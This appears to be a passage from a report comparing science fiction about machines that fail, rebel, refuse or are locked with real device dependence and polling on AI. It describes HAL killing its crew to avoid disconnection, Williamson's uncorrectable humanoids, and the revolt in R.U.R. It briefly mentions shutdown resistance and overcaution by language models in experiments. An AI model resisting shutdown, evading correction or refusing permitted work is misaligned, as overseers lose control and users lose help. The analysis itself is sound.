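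The plot doesn't require the Machine to have intentions. Kuno says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die", but worn parts and lost knowledge explain the breakdown. In this report's terms, the breakdown is a failure, and it is fatal because people have no fallback.

The story is less realistic about repair and competition. Vashti depends on the Machine for everything, and nobody can restart it. Wuhan, by contrast, had rival robotaxis, and Spain and Portugal had engineers who could restart their grid. A world like Forster's might follow if such engineers retired and nobody replaced them. In his story, the exiles on the surface survive because they already live without the Machine.

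Forster later described the story as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's visions of a perfect future. Jonsson, in *Man is the Measure*, reads it as expressing the anxiety of a society that was industrialising fast and relying more and more on machines. The story is useful here because it shows skills, alternatives and repairers disappearing well before the machine finally stops, though neither reading makes it a forecast.

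In the film *Leave the World Behind* (2023), set in present-day America, phones, television and navigation suddenly fail while a family is on holiday near New York. When they try to drive away, the road is full of wrecked Teslas, and more arrive with nobody inside and crash into the pile. The film strongly suggests an attack, but the family never learns for certain who is behind it.

The robotaxis in Wuhan stopped instead of crashing, which was much safer. The film depicts the confusion more accurately, since Wuhan's passengers also received no official explanation.

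### Machines that rebel

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) introduced the word "robot". Čapek wrote the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague in 1921. His Robots are artificial people made of something like living tissue, so they are closer to cloned workers than to machines. The factory sells them for $150 each, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and one Robot does the work of two and a half men.

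At first the dependence grows for economic reasons. Any manufacturer that doesn't buy Robots goes out of business. When American workers smash some of the Robots, people give the Robots guns to defend themselves, and governments then buy them as soldiers. Children stop being born. Universities petition for fewer Robots, but the shareholders and governments want more. Nobody dares to demand that production stop, because having Robots do the work is so convenient.

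In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a Robot now and then throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp, treat it as a mechanical fault, and send the Robot to be crushed. A visitor, Helena Glory, suspects it is a kind of revolt. Ten years later a Robot named Radius has an attack and tells her, "I won't work for you." Owners of real devices are more likely to mistake a fault for a decision. But the managers' mistake could also do harm, because a company that treated every refusal as a breakdown would never find out that it was wrong.

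In another scene, the managers have had no news for a week and know that Robots abroad have organised. When the mail boat arrives exactly on time, at 11:30, they drink to punctuality, sure that people have won. But the boat carries only the Robots' leaflets. Its punctuality shows that the system still works, but a system can keep working after people have lost control of it.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, leaflets order the Robots to kill all human beings and then go back to work. The Robots revolt but hardly withdraw their labor, since the factories and railways are supposed to keep running. The plan fails because they have overlooked their dependence on humans to make more Robots. They don't know how to do it themselves, and Helena has burned the only instructions. Even the best Robots last about twenty years. They have spared one man, a builder called Alquist, because he worked with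 his hands, but he can't recreate the formula.

The managers had hoped to use the same dependence in reverse, with people withdrawing from the machines. They planned to escape with the formula and dictate terms. They also wanted to build "National Robots" with different colours and languages, and set them against each other so that they could never unite again. Salib and Goldstein have a similar worry about copies of an AI system.

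Čapek had no interest in forecasting. After a public discussion of the play in London, he complained that critics paid too much attention to the Robots and admitted that he had been much more interested in men, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. English readers know a milder version of the play. The translator, Paul Selver, merged two of the Robots into one character and considerably toned down the ending, according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*.

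### Machines that serve too well

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots take control of people's lives without ever stopping, rebelling or breaking a rule. The robots, called humanoids, are under orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They do every job better than people, and in return their customers sign over their property. To remove dangers, the humanoids take over driving and any work with kitchen knives or carpentry tools. They also count unhappiness as harm, so they give drugs or brain surgery to people who remain unhappy.

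Sledge, who invented the humanoids, tries to destroy the distant central machine that controls them, and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful. Underhill is afraid of the same operation, so he assures them that he is happy too. He sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

Williamson's humanoids follow an instruction that gives safety unlimited weight. Briggs and Scheutz's robot refused to walk off a table until someone promised to catch it, but a humanoid would have refused despite the promise. Current robots run by language models mostly give safety too little weight, although the overcautious GPT models in Alt's tests were a little closer to Williamson's humanoids.

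The usual remedies also fail against the humanoids. Underhill can't dismiss them, and customers everywhere depend on one controller with no independent off switch. Sledge could have repaired his mistake if the machines were corrigible, but he had deliberately made them impossible to change because he feared that people would misuse them. Designers face a dilemma here, because a control for correcting a machine can also let the wrong person corrupt it.

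### Machines that refuse

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the best-known machine that refuses an order. HAL wrongly predicts that a part will fail, and the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and won't let the survivor, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory units by hand.

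In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, the cause is conflicting orders to report accurately and to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts. Conflicting instructions probably also explain much of the resistance in the shutdown experiments with language models, though on a far smaller scale. HAL plans four killings and hides what it knows, and none of the products described here has done anything like that.

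The ending is technically sound because the airlock and the memory units work without HAL's cooperation, and Bowman knows how to use them. Summer Yue stopped her email assistant in much the same way.

In Philip K. Dick's *Ubik* (1969), Joe Chip's apartment door refuses to open unless he pays it five cents, and he is always short of money. He argues that the payment is a tip, but the door tells him to check his purchase contract, which says the fee is mandatory. When he starts to unscrew the bolt with a knife, the door threatens to sue him.

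The door enforces a contract, as the airbag vest does when it stops detecting crashes after a missed payment. It doesn't protect Chip or anyone else. Dick's scene is funny because the sum is so small, but a door that needs money to open could kill someone in a fire. Unlike most modern owners, Chip can get around the restriction by removing the lock with a knife. If the payment check ran on a server, he could take the door apart and still not get it to work normally.

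### Machines that their makers lock

Cory Doctorow's novella "Unauthorized Bread" (2019) is about a toaster that accepts only bread from approved bakers. When the toaster rejects her bread, Salima, a refugee in Boston, learns that its maker has gone bankrupt. Her dishwasher, which accepts only approved dishes, soon stops working too. She finds instructions online for unlocking both and teaches her neighbours. Then the toaster company returns under new owners, and she realises that everyone she has helped may be in legal trouble.

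Owners of the talking robot Moxie faced the same cause of failure, but its supplier, Embodied, gave them a program to replace the company's servers. Salima has to break the lock herself, which could be illegal in the United States, where a 1998 copyright statute restricts getting round digital locks, with only limited exceptions for owners who want to repair their devices. Unlike individual buyers, who can check what a product needs before they pay, Doctorow's tenants have to use the appliances that come with their subsidised apartments.

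In "Common People" (2025), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a teacher named Amanda has a brain tumour, and a company called Rivermind replaces the affected part of her brain with a service streamed from its servers. The operation is free, but the subscription costs $300 a month. She loses consciousness when she travels outside the coverage area. After the company introduces a more expensive plan, Amanda, still on the basic one, starts reciting advertisements mid-conversation without knowing it. Her husband humiliates himself online to pay for an upgrade.

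The bargaining example at the start of the report explains this plot well. Amanda's only alternative to Rivermind is death, so the company can keep raising its price without ever cutting her off. Nobody sells such an implant, and the patients with Second Sight's artificial eyes suffered because the company lost interest in them, not because it pressed them for more money. But both stories depend on patients being unable to change supplier.

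### Hopes and fears in pairs

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at Cambridge, looked for patterns in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. In "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality" (2019), they sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: they lose their identity in the process |
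| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs them any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: AI turns against them |

In their account, each hope turns into its paired fear when people lose control. *R.U.R.* shows two of the pairs. The general manager promises a world without work, but people become superfluous, and the Robots that governments bought as soldiers then turn on everyone. Underhill gets a life of ease but becomes obsolete. Vashti has every wish fulfilled but can hardly bear to be in the same room as her son.

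The scheme works less well for breakdowns and unpaid bills. When Forster's Machine stops, the worst thing that happens to Vashti is suffocation rather than alienation. Salima's toaster hasn't escaped control, because its maker controls it completely. To cover such cases, the scheme would have to include who has control as well as whether people have lost it.

Other researchers object to reading the stories so literally. Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who writes about science fiction, argues that AI in fiction is mostly a metaphor for human problems such as oppression, and that films give machines human motives because drama needs them. On this view it is a mistake to treat *R.U.R.* as a prediction about robots, and Čapek told his critics roughly the same thing. The findings also depend on which works researchers choose. Cave and Dihal drew mainly on English-language culture, and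 later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a book on how other parts of the world picture intelligent machines.

With Kate Coughlan, they also tested the eight hopes and fears on about 1,000 people in Britain. Only ease, one of the four hopes, excited people more than it worried them. Many respondents felt they had no influence over how AI develops. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, a concern closer to Doctorow's fiction than to the story of HAL, in which the machine itself refuses to cooperate.

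### What people tell pollsters

Polls show widespread unease about AI, much of it about dependence. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in the United States how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% more excited than concerned, and 38% equally concerned and excited.

Pew also asked whether AI would make people better or worse at certain things. It found that 53% expected people to get worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected them to get better. The figures were 50% and 5% for forming meaningful relationships, and 38% and 29% for solving problems. Among those who considered AI's risks to society high, the most common reason, given by 27% in their own words, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections.

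Attitudes vary a lot between countries. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more excited or concerned about AI. Half of people in Italy and the United States were mainly concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea. The median across all the countries was 34%.

In a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until developers can prove it safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for limits on such systems. The question was about a future technology, so the answers are weak evidence of how people feel about devices they already own, such as thermostats.

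Self-driving cars are a closer example of AI embedded in everyday devices. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to drive them, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Most of these drivers don't yet depend on self-driving cars, so they may be worried about a crash rather than about having to drive again after ten years without doing it.

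None of these questions measures dependence as the report defines it. Whether someone worries that AI makes people worse at solving problems doesn't show, for example, whether their boiler has a manual switch. A more useful survey would name a product, ask respondents what they would do if it stopped working for a week, and then check whether their plan would succeed. The check is needed because people can misjudge their own abilities, as the Turkish students did.

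### Does fiction distort the debate?

Critics complain that fiction draws attention to killer robots and away from more likely problems. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, warned in 2018 that popular stories about AI focus too much on human-like machines and extreme outcomes, which could skew public debate and policy. A server outage like the one that kept Eight Sleep's beds hot is harder to dramatize than a character like HAL, who has a voice and a motive.

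Fiction also misleads by showing the audience what the machine is doing. Viewers see HAL read the astronauts' lips, so they know it is acting deliberately when it later refuses to let one of them back into the ship. The owner of a real device can't see what it is doing, so someone who learned about machines from films may suspect a motive before checking the battery, network and subscription.

In *Can AI Teach Our Grandmothers To Suck Eggs?* (2025), a prize-winning student essay, Tempany argues that AI isn't innately evil, despite what films such as *2001* suggest, and blames how people use it. He prefers a line from the essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson, who wrote in 1841 that civilised man had built a coach and lost the use of his feet. Emerson's line expresses the worry about deskilling more than a century before *2001*, and it involves no hostile machine.

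Writers can also use the language of revolt to discuss quite different harms. Defector's *Butlerian Jihad Now* takes its headline from Herbert's holy war against thinking machines, but the column is about a chatbot that imitated friendship to a suicidal teenager. Its author imagines a wearable device that makes thirsty people feel as if they have drunk water. The device would work perfectly and never disobey, yet its owner could die from relying on it. The column's argument is about companies that sell an imitation of something people need.

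It is harder to show that stories change what people believe. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have influenced them, but other differences between viewers and non-viewers could also explain the result. Pew's survey offers some evidence that films haven't convinced Americans that revolt is the main danger, because the most common worry was losing skills and connections.

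Fiction covered the duller problems early. Forster described a worldwide bed failure 116 years before Eight Sleep's outage, Dick wrote about a door that charges for opening, and Doctorow's story about a toaster that stops working appeared five years before Moxie's maker announced that it was closing. These examples are less impressive than they first seem, because readers remember the stories that came true and forget the many that didn't. Doctorow was also describing an existing practice, since Nest had shut down the Revolv home hub in 2016.

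These stories are more useful for working out consequences than for predicting events. A contract might include a clause under which a device blocks itself if it can't reach a server for a year. Doctorow makes the effects of such a clause easier to see by showing a woman who wants toast, a company that no longer exists and a block of neighbours with the same appliance. A revolt story can serve the same purpose if readers look past the revolt. In *R.U.R.* the killing starts late, after years in which people could have stopped making Robots but found it too convenient to keep making them.
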